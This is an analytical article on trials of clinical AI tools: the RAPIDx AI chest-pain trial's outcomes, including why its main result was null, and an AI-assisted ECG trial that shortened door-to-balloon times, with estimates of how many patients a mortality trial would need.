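The RAPIDx AI trial ran in 12 emergency departments from April to December 2023. Six had the tool and six continued as before. *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The trial was open-label, so doctors knew whether they had the tool, but the reviewers who judged the outcomes did not. The researchers had planned for 20,000 patients. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), 14,131 took part, and the main analysis covered the 3,029 who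 had raised troponin and a suspected heart problem.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Catheterization, in patients whom the tool did not class as type 1 | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statin treatment, in patients whom the tool classed as type 1 | 82% | 68% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, in patients sent straight home | 0.86% | 1.1% |

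The tool did not improve the trial's main outcome, shown in the first row. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.14. Among all 14,131 patients, the rates were 9.4% with the tool and 10.4% without it. This difference would be borderline statistically significant if patients had been randomized individually. But the trial randomized only 12 hospitals, so differences between the hospitals could easily explain it.

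The tool did seem to change what doctors did. The researchers ran its classification in both groups of hospitals, so each comparison is between patients it classified the same way. When the tool did not suggest a type 1 heart attack, doctors with access to it ordered about four fewer catheterizations per 100 patients. The press release also reports more use of clot-preventing drugs in the type 1 group (56% against 44%), but the patient count beside the 56% works out to 82%, so that figure needs checking against a full publication.

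The American College of Cardiology interprets the lower rate of catheterization, without an increase in early harm, as a sign that the tool is fairly safe. However, the main safety result concerns patients who went straight home from the emergency department, and many of those who avoided catheterization were probably in hospital. The six-month outcome is better evidence for them. It did not worsen across all patients with raised troponin, but harm to a group of about 50 people who missed a useful procedure would barely affect that overall result.

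One possible explanation for why better treatment did not improve outcomes is that too few patients received anything different. The tool classed 303 of its 1,568 patients as type 1, and statin use in that group was 14 percentage points higher than in the control hospitals. This means fewer than three additional patients on statins per 100 patients overall. Even on the generous assumption that a statin prevented a fifth of all events within six months, the overall rate would fall by only about 0.14 percentage points. The average patient was also 75 years old, and many of the readmissions in the main outcome may have had little to do with the first diagnosis.

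The trial's lead author favours another explanation, that doctors did not rely on the tool enough. The published percentages are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the first explanation is right, greater trust in the tool would mostly reduce the number of catheterizations, and a later trial should look for savings and fewer complications rather than fewer deaths.

### Minutes saved and lives saved

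An ECG tool for STEMI can improve outcomes more directly, because it can speed up a treatment that works best when given early. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* summarizes a randomized trial by Lin and colleagues comparing AI-assisted ECG reading with standard care. The tool significantly shortened both the time from arrival to the opening of the artery and the time from ECG to treatment. Unlike the registry comparison for Queen of Hearts, the trial measured a change in care.

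It is much harder to test whether the shorter times save lives. If delay itself causes the 7.5% relative increase in deaths associated with each half-hour, saving ten minutes would prevent about one death in 40. If 10% of STEMI patients would otherwise die within the year, the tool would lower this to 9.75%, and a trial would need more than 200,000 STEMI patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Trials of these tools will therefore mostly measure time saved, and any estimate of lives saved will depend on the observed link between delay and death. That link could overstate the benefit of faster ECG readings, because patients who arrive late or have complicated heart attacks may take longer to treat and also be more likely to die.
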